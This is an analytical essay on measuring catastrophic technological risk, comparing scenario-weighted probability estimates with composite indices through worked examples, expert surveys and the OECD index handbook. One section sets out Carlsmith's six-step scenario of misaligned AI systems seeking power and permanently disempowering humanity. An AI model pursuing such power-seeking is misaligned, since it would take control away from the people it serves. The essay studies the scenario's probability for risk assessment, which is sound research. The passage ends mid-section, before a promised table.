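# Composite indices and weighted scenarios as measures of catastrophic technological risk

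## What the two methods are, and the argument for replacing one with the other

A catastrophic technological risk is the possibility that a technology will do harm on a very large scale, through an accident, deliberate misuse or unintended effects. Nuclear power, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are common examples. Authors set different thresholds for "catastrophic". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths and severe disruption of the world's political order as examples of the scale of harm it covers.

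People who decide how much to spend on preventing a technological catastrophe want to know how large the risk is. Few or no such catastrophes have happened, so they can rarely estimate the risk by counting past cases. In the weighted-scenario method, people describe ways a catastrophe could happen and judge how likely and how harmful each one is. A composite index combines current measurements, such as test scores or incident counts, into a single score. Critics of weighted scenarios often say the numbers are guesswork, which makes a composite index look like an attractive replacement.

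### Risk and scenarios

Risk analysts still use a definition from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To analyse a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer to the first question is a scenario, meaning a described chain of events that leads from a cause to a harm. Kaplan and Garrick give each scenario *s* a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and they define the risk as the whole set of these triplets:

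R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

They object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence". Multiplying makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance, so they prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. They also treat each scenario as a category, so "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes. The analyst has to choose categories that do not overlap, so that no event appears twice. They add a final category, "other", for anything nobody has thought of, and it needs a probability too.

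Engineers developed this style of analysis for machines. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which analysts broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures, assigned a probability to each, and worked through the combinations. This analysis suits systems whose failure modes engineers can list in advance. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI systems do not meet this condition.

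To produce a scenario-weighted estimate, analysts estimate the probability and harm of each scenario and combine the results into a risk figure. For AI, most of these probabilities come from people's judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar exercise, in which 272 experts from 37 countries estimated the probability of different levels of harm over five years for each kind of risk in a standard list. The crudest version uses a single scenario and is known in the field as P(doom), a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating it.

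### Indicators and indices

An indicator is a measured quantity used as a sign or a part of the thing of interest. The number of laboratory accidents reported in a year, for instance, could be an indicator of biological risk. A composite index is a single number made by rescaling several indicators to a common range, giving each a weight, and combining them. The Human Development Index, for example, combines figures on health, education and income. A component is an indicator, or a group of indicators, that enters the formula as one term.

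Discussions of indices often use two ideas from statistics, correlation and type of scale. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities move together. If countries with more laboratories also tend to have more accidents, the correlation between the two counts is positive. An ordinal scale gives only an order. A category 4 hurricane is stronger than a category 2 hurricane, but not necessarily twice as strong. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the thing and equal steps mean equal amounts, so "twice as much" makes sense. Deaths and probabilities are both measured on ratio scales.

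### One invented case, worked both ways

Suppose a government wants to assess a technology over the next ten years. Its experts agree on three mutually exclusive scenarios and define a catastrophe as any event that kills at least a million people.

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1 million | 20,000 |
| B | 1% | 10 million | 100,000 |
| C | 0.5% | 100 million | 500,000 |
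| Total | 3.5% | | 620,000 |

Because at most one of the scenarios can happen, the probabilities add up to a 3.5% chance of catastrophe. The last column adds up to 620,000 expected deaths, which is an average over all the ways the decade could go, not the death toll of any one scenario. About four fifths of that total comes from scenario C, the least likely of the three, so an error in judging scenario C matters more than an error in judging either of the others.

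The case also shows why Kaplan and Garrick distrust a single figure. A 62% chance of a million deaths would also give 620,000 expected deaths, but few governments would respond to the two risks in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve showing the probability of *at least* a given amount of damage. Here the curve has three steps: 3.5% for a million deaths or more, 1.5% for ten million or more, and 0.5% for a hundred million.

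Now suppose that a second team builds an index for the same technology. It picks three indicators for which higher values are worse:

- a test of what the technology can do, on which it scores 80 points out of 100
- reported incidents, of which there were 50 last year, on a range that the team sets at 0 to 100
- the share of operators without an outside audit, which is 20%

After rescaling, the indicators stand at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. With equal weights the index is their average:

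(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.5

This 0.5 has no unit, because the team divided each value, whether in points, incidents or percent, by the length of its range. The index therefore depends on the ranges the team chooses. If the team extends the incident scale to 200, the second indicator drops to 0.25 and the index falls to about 0.42, although nothing about the technology has changed.

The index value of 0.5 is also not a probability. In Kaplan and Garrick's explanation, someone who gives an event a probability of 0.5 is as confident that it will happen as they are of drawing a coupon numbered 500 or lower from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability therefore has to refer to an event, and in practice to a period in which the event may happen, but the index specifies neither. Reading 0.5 as the chance of catastrophe would overstate the experts' estimate of 3.5% by a factor of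 about fourteen. The index also gives no information about severity, since the same three measurements could occur in a world where only scenario A is possible or in one where only scenario C is. At best, the index is an ordinal measure of risk, meaning that a technology at 0.6 may be more dangerous than one at 0.5, and even that ranking needs evidence.

Real scores are easy to misread in the same way. *CORTEX* (2025), a scoring scheme for weaknesses in AI systems, uses fixed weights and gives the adversarial use of AI across the life cycle of infrastructure a score of 0.512, which is labelled "Moderate". This score does not mean a 51% chance of any event. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against a similar misreading of their own quantity, the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. They caution that neither side of the gap has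 an agreed measure and that the gap does not give a probability of catastrophe.

The index does have one clear advantage, which is that an outsider can verify its inputs by repeating the test, recounting the incidents and checking the audits. There is no comparable way to verify that scenario B has a probability of 1% rather than 3%.

### The argument for replacement

One argument for replacing scenario-weighted estimates with indices starts from that advantage. The version below is reconstructed from claims that people make separately, and none of the authors named here defends all of it.

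1. The weights in scenario estimates, meaning the judged probabilities and harms, are subjective and unreliable.
2. An index of measured indicators contains less judgement.
3. An index measures the risk if its components pass factor analysis (a family of methods that explain correlations among indicators by a few unobserved variables) and are independent of one another.
4. Such an index tells a decision-maker what the scenario estimate told.

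If all four hold, a government loses nothing by switching and gains a more reliable number.

Premise 1 has the most open support. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues by elimination. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with the record of similar events, a theory of how the event comes about, or personal judgement. Forecasts of asteroid impacts can draw on both a record and a theory, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. The essay argues that forecasts of human extinction through AI have neither, so they rest on judgement alone, and experts' judgements differ by orders of magnitude. It objects only to using such forecasts in public policy, not to making them as an academic activity.

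Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. He uses the example of a die with only three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a degree of belief of 1/6 in rolling a star, because one of the six sides is known to have one. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, based on the visible sides, but that would hide how much is unknown. Lohn thinks this kind of ignorance dominates the question of AI catastrophe, which makes probability a poor tool for it.

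Kaplan and Garrick would resist premise 1, at least as a reason to give up on probabilities. They take a probability to express a state of knowledge, and think people with too little data have nothing else to use. The dispute is over whether one number can express a state of knowledge that is mostly ignorance. Lohn's die is a good reason to doubt that it can. But his remedy, asking experts for belief and plausibility separately, is still a way of collecting judgements, so one can accept premise 1 without adopting an index.

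Murphy and Matthews (2026) are the clearest advocates of premise 2. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, they offer organisations 64 observable factors to replace intuitive ratings of likelihood and impact. They address ordinary business uses of AI, such as a hiring tool that turns out to be biased, and make no claim about catastrophes. They also say that nobody can remove judgement altogether, and that it would be undesirable to try.

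Murphy and Matthews also come close to premise 4. They hold that organisations can assess the conditions that make a system vulnerable more reliably than they can predict failures, and that executives can act on documented evidence about those conditions. This is weaker than premise 4, which says that such evidence conveys everything a probability would. None of these authors argues for premise 3. The argument includes it because a careful average of irrelevant measurements would also involve little judgement. It therefore needs a test of whether an index measures risk or something else.

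The argument depends heavily on premise 4. Suppose the imaginary government can pay for a safeguard that halves the probability of scenario C. By the scenario estimate, the benefit is 250,000 fewer expected deaths, which the government can compare with the cost. The index might not change, and if it fell by 0.05, nobody could say what that was worth.

### An early move away from stated probabilities

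A defender of replacement could answer that decision-makers do not need such precision. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) made an early proposal along these lines. It proposed a scale covering every risk that threatens humanity, similar to the Torino scale that astronomers use to tell the public how worrying an asteroid is.

They object to stated probabilities partly because an event that can happen only once has no frequency, and no later observation could show that a probability of extinction was wrong. The data are also thin. They cite a survey that put the chance of human extinction in the 21st century at 19% as an example of meaningless precision, since at best one can estimate the order of magnitude. Risks also interact, so the danger from one depends on whether another happens first. A probability alone also leaves out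 much that matters for policy, such as how urgent the risk is and whether anyone can prevent it.

The proposed substitute has six colours. Each colour corresponds to a level of preventive action and, where figures exist, to a range of probabilities for human extinction within 100 years. The levels of action come from earlier work by Tonn and Steifel.

| Colour | Probability band | Level of action | Example |
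|---|---|---|---|
| White | below 0.00001% | do nothing | the Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | minor tax incentives | impact of a very large asteroid |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | major public programmes | supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | 10–100% | rationing, command-and-control regulation | failure to control AI |
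| Purple | imminent | economy on an extreme war footing | a crisis about to become a world war |

When a risk's probability is unknown, experts may still agree on a colour based on what they know of its scope and severity. Turchin and Denkenberger treat AI this way and rate it red. Severity seems to have contributed to the rating, because a second chart in their paper appears to place non-aligned AI in the 1% to 10% band, among catastrophes that end all life on Earth.

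Experts choose the scale's colours by judgement, not from measured indicators, so it is not a composite index. It supports the argument for replacement by giving a reason to think that a coarse signal can be enough. Turchin and Denkenberger maintain that preventive action hardly depends on the exact probability, and that a 5% and a 25% chance of an asteroid impact would need nearly the same response. Their own table does not quite support this. It puts 5% in orange, where the response is a very large research project, and 25% in red, where the response is rationing. The difficulty is greater for AI, where they acknowledge that expert estimates run from "impossible" to "inevitable", a range that covers every colour on the scale.

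### Three different proposals

People who call for more measurement and less guesswork in risk assessment may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The most ambitious proposal is to replace the scenario estimate with an index. In the invented case, the government would publish an index value of 0.5 instead of 3.5% and 620,000 deaths. Only this proposal needs all four premises.

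A more modest proposal is to publish an index beside the scenario estimate. The argument then no longer needs premise 4, because the estimate is still available to anyone who has to weigh costs and benefits. The index only has to add something useful. If it rose for three years while the experts' estimate stayed at 3.5%, that would be a good reason to ask the experts why.

The remaining proposal is to use indicators as inputs to the scenarios. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for instance, experts use evidence such as benchmark scores to estimate the factors of a scenario model. Murphy and Matthews are closer to this approach than their criticism of subjective ratings might suggest, since they use observable factors to support ratings of likelihood and impact.

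The invented case shows the difference between replacing the scenarios with the index and using the test score to update them. If the technology's score rises from 80 to 95, the index goes from 0.5 to 0.55, and under replacement that is all the government learns. If the experts use the score to update the scenarios, they might conclude that scenario B has become twice as likely, at 2%. The chance of catastrophe then rises to 4.5% and expected deaths to 720,000. These figures mean the same thing as before, but they still depend on the experts' judgement that 15 more points on a test should double the probability of scenario B.

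## Scenario-weighted estimates and how far they can be trusted

Premise 1 of the argument for replacement is that scenario estimates are subjective and unreliable. Hardly anyone disputes that they are subjective, but their unreliability needs a closer look because estimates can go wrong in several ways, some easier to fix than others. AI is a useful test case because individuals, expert panels and forecasters have all tried to quantify its risk.

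### One scenario in six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability of a single scenario, in which people lose control of AI systems before 2070 and the systems permanently take power from humanity. The scenario involves systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power. The danger comes from misaligned systems, which here means systems that seek power in unintended ways because of flaws in their objectives.

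Carlsmith divides the scenario into six steps and gives each a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability), assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Credence | A reason it might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | specialised systems that do not plan may do most of the work |
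| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | earlier, smaller incidents may prompt people to act |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | society may still correct the problem |
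| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | the systems may create a good future |

Multiplying the credences gives the probability that all six steps happen:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. Multiplying the credences is valid even though the steps depend on one another, because each credence already assumes the earlier steps have happened. As Carlsmith notes, the result goes wrong if the forecaster misjudges what the world would be like after those steps.

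In May 2022 he added a note that raised his estimate to more than 10%. Certainty that such systems are feasible would raise the product only to 7.9%, so he must have become more pessimistic about a later step or about scenarios outside the six steps.

Small differences in judgement compound in a calculation like this one. Raising Carlsmith's probability for each of the first five steps by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own probabilities, the results ran from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He takes this instability as a reason not to put much weight on the numbers.

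### From one judge to many

Carlsmith explains his reasoning at length, but the credences are still one person's opinion. Estimates based on opinion are common in this field. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on hazards such as human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. In 45% of them, including every source on AI, the numbers came at least partly from somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

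The review also rates ten methods on a four-point scale from very low to high. "Rigour" is how well a method uses the limited evidence, "uncertainty" is how well it handles doubt, "accessibility" is how easily a small research group can apply it, and "utility" is how much it helps with policy and communication. These are the ratings for six of the ten methods:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
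|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual opinion | low/medium | very low | high | low |
| Opinion survey | medium | low | medium | low |
| Structured elicitation | high/medium | medium | low | medium |
| Prediction market | medium | low | medium | low |
| Bayesian network | high/medium | high | low | medium |
| Adapting an existing large-scale model | high | high | very low | high |

(A Bayesian network is a diagram of the conditions that can lead to a failure, with probabilities for how each condition depends on others.)

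The ratings are themselves informal judgements, but they show why AI is a hard case. The method rated best for rigour, uncertainty and utility needs an established model to adapt, and Beard and colleagues list uses of it for pandemics, climate change and asteroids but none for AI. For AI they recommend more structured ways of combining expert opinions, such as the Delphi method. Experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, and after each round they can revise their answers in light of a summary of the group's answers and reasons. Nobody had used the Delphi method to quantify existential risk when they wrote their review.

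*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk, held between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

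Experts did this under two conditions. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the five risks that experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
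|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the last of the five, false information, was at 12.8%, and 18 of the 24 risks were at 10% or more. With mitigations, five risks were still above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more. The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence, and different experts may have imagined different policies.

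Adding these figures together would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, which breaks Kaplan and Garrick's rule against overlapping scenarios. Depending on how much the five risks coincide, the business-as-usual figures are compatible with anything from a 21.5% to an almost 90% chance (their sum) that at least one risk leads to a catastrophe. The researchers did not ask for that combined probability.

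### Disagreement between judges

The other large exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues reported in 2023. It brought together experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting near-term events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites a tournament estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century, and a range of 0.01% to 0.35% from forecasting tournaments for a catastrophe by 2030.

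The Delphi panel's 21.5% is about sixty times the top of that range. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The tournament required 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's financial threshold is low enough to include a disaster as expensive as Hurricane Katrina, which Carlsmith says cost about $160 billion. Someone could accept both figures without contradiction.

Experts on a risk tend to give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, even within a tournament where both groups answer the same questions, so definitions do not explain all the differences between estimates. One explanation is that the experts know more. The Delphi researchers chose specialists because they thought that generalists lacked the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. Another explanation is selection, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI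 risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Carlsmith makes the same point about himself and the people he discusses these questions with.

A track record would normally settle which experts to believe. In Roger Cooke's method, for example, experts first answer test questions with known answers, and those who do well get more weight in the final average. No such test questions exist for catastrophes. Superforecasters do have a track record, but Beard and colleagues note that their accuracy fell significantly on questions more than 12 months ahead. Their record is therefore weak evidence that their forecasts for 2070, or even 2030, are accurate.

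Researchers who use the same method can still reach very different answers. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and one by Fouchier, of the risk that laboratory research on more dangerous forms of influenza would start a pandemic. Both estimates come from the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes control, yet they differ by a factor of more than ten million.

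Averaging many opinions can cancel out individual errors, but only if the errors are largely independent. Members of a close-knit field may share the same bias, and a Delphi study shows each member what the others think. Averages can also behave oddly in a scenario with several steps. Suppose three experts judge two steps as follows:

| Expert | First step | Second step, given the first | Both steps |
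|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The experts' median estimate for each step is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives 25%. Multiplying each expert's two answers first, then taking the median of the results, gives 9%. An organiser can therefore report either 25% or 9% as the group's view from the same answers. Beard and colleagues warn of this problem in surveys that ask separately about the arrival of superintelligent AI and about extinction if it arrives.

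### Sensitivity to wording and decomposition

Even a single judge with stable beliefs may give different estimates depending on how the question is divided. Carlsmith warns that his result may depend on the number of steps. Many people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each added step lowers the product. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step cannot give a ten-step scenario more than about 35%, or a twenty-step scenario more than about 12%, however strong the evidence.

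Describing a scenario in fewer steps can hide how many separate things have to go wrong, which makes the scenario seem more likely than it is. The outcome may also happen in a way the steps leave out. Carlsmith's example is AI systems that seek power without meeting his definition of advanced, planning systems. He therefore treats the 5% as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

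As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument in three steps, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to the original estimate. This is mild reassurance at best, because he had already worked out the six-step version and deliberately tried to keep his probabilities consistent, so the two results are not independent. A better test would give the two versions to different people.

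Wording also affects group estimates. The Delphi researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophic harm from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot testing, because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level of their own. The researchers also caution that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line, so the count of 18 risks out of 24 is less reliable than it looks.

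Careful wording can also improve experts' answers. When David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended at first to dismiss the possibility. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why it could not happen, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Beard and colleagues report that most gave useful answers and agreed fairly well. Only one still considered the event impossible, now on the grounds that public health measures would always be sufficient. The first answers seem to have reflected unfamiliarity with the question more than a settled view of the risk.

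### Scenarios nobody has listed

Better questions and better judges cannot help with a scenario that nobody has thought of. Such scenarios belong in Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other". Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two is an allowance for that category, but it covers only catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and not, for example, those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. The Delphi study covers a much wider range of catastrophes, but the researchers acknowledge that some may not fit any of their 24 categories.

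Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to shrink the unlisted part. They sort possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has imagined. Each new written scenario moves an event from the third group to the second, and an analyst can then begin to estimate its probability and cost.

They base this work on an existing US programme for terrorism insurance, in which insurers receive a detailed description of a hypothetical attack and estimate their losses. In one case, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium and 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta on a weekday morning, and the wind carries the caesium about ten kilometres. The estimates cover property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical treatment.

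For AI, Carpenter and colleagues want two separate groups to do this work repeatedly:

1. An agency writes a detailed scenario, including the actors, their actions and the points at which a different action would have prevented the catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate the scenario's probability and the losses it would cause.
3. The agency combines these estimates with what people have learned from real events, publishes the result and writes another scenario.

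Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to let the underwriters be sceptical. Writers have to imagine something terrible in convincing detail, and a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who had no part in writing it are freer to give it a probability close to zero. The proposal could therefore lower exaggerated estimates as well as raise incomplete ones.

The mathematics behind the proposal treats catastrophes as sudden losses that arrive at random. If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and each one costs ξ on average, the expected annual loss is λ × ξ. An analyst who does not work through imagined scenarios may still think of this one with some probability π. On average, the analyst's estimate then differs from the full one by

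(π − 1) × λ × ξ

Suppose a type of AI accident has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $200 billion, so the expected loss is $2 billion a year. If an analyst has a one in four chance of thinking of it, their estimate will, on average, leave out $1.5 billion of that loss.

However, this formula measures error against the underwriters' estimate, not the truth. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that underwriters cannot check their figures for an event that has not happened. Their model allows for random errors but assumes that these average out to zero. That is optimistic, because underwriters share a profession and much of their information, so they may err in the same direction. The researchers also consider the case where underwriters are as alarmed as the writers. An inflated figure would then enter the estimate uncorrected, and a single scenario could be enough to make a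 regulator ban or delay a technology without good reason.

The insurance precedent supports the proposal only in part. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly estimate losses, whereas for AI they would also have to judge how likely the event is, which is harder. Details such as the street corner and the wind help an insurer work out the damage, but the chance of that exact attack is negligible. To estimate risk usefully, underwriters need to price the whole class of similar attacks, and deciding how wide that class is raises the problem of decomposition again.

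The agency will miss some scenarios however many it writes, and the method gives no estimate for those. Carpenter and colleagues add that analysts who work through a long list may become overconfident and underestimate the risk from scenarios that aren't on it. The list is still useful, because a government can prepare for a subway attack using an AI-designed poison only after someone has thought of it.

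### Value judgements inside the numbers

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that estimates of existential risk also contain moral views, which readers may not notice or share. They focus on definitions from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development" as an existential catastrophe. His examples include a failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology, so a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress falls into the same category as extinction through nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree, and want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of what humanity should become.

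In Carlsmith's estimate, such a moral view has its own step, so a reader can see how much it affects the total. The last step, that the loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, depends on what makes the future valuable. Carlsmith gives it 95%, while admitting that he has not thought about it very much. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that the AI systems would create a good future can change it to 50%, which lowers the total to 2.7%.

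In the Delphi study, the value judgements are in the scale of harm. A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion both count as the lower limit of catastrophic harm. The researchers did not intend this as an exchange rate, which would value one life at $100,000, and they say that the levels may not match across types of harm. The scale also has no separate category for harm to animals or AI systems. Someone has to make choices like these before experts can rate severity, and more accurate probabilities would not remove the need for them.

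This objection is a reason to make the definitions more open, and perhaps to give more people a say in them, but not to reject probabilities as such. People with very different moral views can still ask how likely an event is once the organisers have defined it, for example as a million deaths by 2030.

### Scoring and disputing a stated probability

Defenders of these estimates reply that putting a number on a judgement opens it to criticism. Carlsmith concedes that his steps are too loosely worded for a prediction market, but he still prefers numbers to phrases such as "significant risk" because they make disagreement more productive. Someone who thinks he overestimates the difficulty of building aligned systems can replace his 40% with 20%, which lowers the overall estimate to 2.6%. Both then know which step they disagree about, and evidence about how well training removes power-seeking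 would help them settle it.

Forecasters can also score probabilities once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Suppose one expert gives each of ten events a 20% chance and another gives each a 2% chance. If two of the events happen, the first expert scores 0.16 and the second about 0.19. If none happen, the first scores 0.04 and the second 0.0004.

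The Delphi estimates can be roughly tested in this way. If 18 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm and the other six at least 5%, about two of the 24 should cause such harm by late 2030. A count of zero would be some evidence against the higher figures, but it would not prove the panel wrong, because one event could count under several headings and governments may by then have taken measures that the business-as-usual condition excludes.

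Beard and colleagues report that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, yet few of those who estimate existential risks mention having had any. They suspect that researchers are vague mainly to protect their reputations, since admitting doubt may make them seem less credible and setting out each step makes their mistakes easier to find. More training and openness would make the estimates somewhat more reliable without replacing the method.

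Scoring forecasts helps least for the most severe outcomes because, as Turchin and Denkenberger point out, nobody could check a forecast of extinction. In Carlsmith's scenario, people could observe whether companies build the systems he describes and whether those systems cause a trillion dollars of damage, and could revise the estimate before the later steps. They could not learn in the same way from humanity's permanent loss of power, so readers can judge his estimate for that step only by the reasons he gives.

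## How a composite risk index is built and where judgement enters

The figures in an index may come from measurement, but someone has to choose them, put them on a common scale and decide how to combine them. Premise 2 of the argument for replacement is that an index contains less judgement than a scenario estimate. Whether that is true depends on how many of these decisions can be settled with data.

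The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a widely used guide to building composite indices. It divides the process into ten steps, from defining the subject to presenting the results, but acknowledges that the work depends more on the builder's craftsmanship than on agreed scientific rules.

The running example is the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations published in 2001 to compare how well countries create and use technology. It averages eight indicators, such as patents per person and mean years of schooling. It measures achievement rather than danger, but building it required the same kinds of decisions as building a risk index.

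### Choosing what to measure

The first step is to define the subject. The OECD advises builders to start from what they want to measure rather than from the data they have. Economic theory supplies much of the definition of gross domestic product, including what to count (goods and services) and how to weight it (by price). Newer subjects have no such theory, and the OECD warns that indices of them may be very subjective.

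Catastrophic risk from a technology is a subject of this kind. The index in the invented case averaged a test score (a capability), a count of incidents (past harm) and the share of operators without an outside audit (a missing precaution). Another team could reasonably leave out any of them. The OECD cautions against a similar mixture in indices of innovation. An index of innovation performance should count new products and either leave out research spending or use it only to express output per unit of input.

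Once builders have a definition, they still have to choose indicators for it, and there may be no single correct set. The 2017 version of INFORM, an index of the risk that a country will suffer a humanitarian crisis, had 54 core indicators, according to PreventionWeb's *Index for risk management INFORM concept and methodology report*. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, counted 74 in the 2024 version. The Joint Research Centre's *Incorporating epidemics risk in the INFORM Global Risk Index* describes the addition of epidemics to the hazards that INFORM covers. Before that change, the risk of an epidemic did not affect a country's score.

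### Gaps in the data and a common scale

Most data sets have gaps, and the right way to fill them depends on why the values are missing. An average of the known values may be a fair substitute if the gaps are random, but not if the value itself affects whether it is reported. The OECD gives the example of rich households being less likely to report their income, and points out that no statistical test can detect this pattern. The same problem could easily affect a count of accidents, because the operators with the worst records have the most reason to leave accidents unreported.

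Developers of an index make a judgement about missing data even when they leave a gap unfilled. INFORM's score for a country's communications is the average of four indicators: adult literacy, access to electricity, internet use and mobile phone subscriptions. Luxembourg has no literacy figure, so the developers average the other three. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek calculate that this has the same effect as giving Luxembourg a literacy rate of 95%, the rate in Malaysia. They suggest that an expert's guess might be better.

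The next step is to put the indicators on a common scale. Many builders use min-max rescaling, which gives the lowest value 0 and the highest value 1:

rescaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The builder has to decide where the minimum and maximum come from. If they are the lowest and highest values in the data, one extreme case can change everyone's score. Suppose three operators report 10, 20 and 30 incidents. Their rescaled values are 0, 0.5 and 1. If a fourth operator joins with 210 incidents, the first three values become 0, 0.05 and 0.1. These scores are almost identical, so how the three operators rank against one another will depend on the other indicators.

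INFORM's developers avoid this by setting limits from ten years of data, leaving out the outliers. Any value beyond a limit gets the same score as the limit. This is sensible when an outlier is likely to be an error or a freak result. It is less suitable for an index of catastrophic risk, where the difference between a very bad value and an unprecedented one may matter most.

Builders can also rescale by replacing values with ranks, which removes the influence of outliers but discards the size of the differences. They can measure how far each value is from the average in standard deviations, which gives extreme values more influence. Or they can take logarithms first, as the United Nations did for telephones and electricity, on the grounds that an extra telephone line adds less to a country that already has many. Choosing a method means judging how much a difference at one end of the scale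 matters compared with a difference at the other.

### What a weight means

The builder then gives each component a weight. The most common index is a weighted arithmetic mean, in which the weights *w* add up to 1 and each *I* is a rescaled component:

index = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + w_QI_Q

The weights in this formula determine how much one component must change to offset a change in another, though people tend to read them as statements of importance. If one component has a weight of 0.75 and another has 0.25, a rise of 0.1 in the first cancels out a fall of 0.3 in the second. By choosing these weights, the builder has in effect judged the two changes to be equivalent.

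The rate of exchange also depends on the scales. In the invented case, the three weights were equal, the incident scale ran from 0 to 100, and the audit scale ran from 0% to 100%, so one extra incident cancelled out a fall of one percentage point in the share of unaudited operators. When the team extended the incident scale to 200, it took two extra incidents to cancel out the same fall, although the weights were the same and nobody had changed their mind about how much incidents matter.

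When index builders ask experts to set the weights, one common method is to have each expert divide 100 points among the components. The experts probably think about importance, but the OECD notes that they may instead think about urgency and give more points to a problem they feel governments have neglected. The formula then uses their answers as rates of exchange between components, although the experts were not asked what those rates should be.

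Other methods include asking experts to compare indicators in pairs and using factor analysis to derive the weights from the correlations among indicators. The OECD applied several of them to the Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries. The table shows the weights of two of the eight indicators and the ranks of three countries under four methods.

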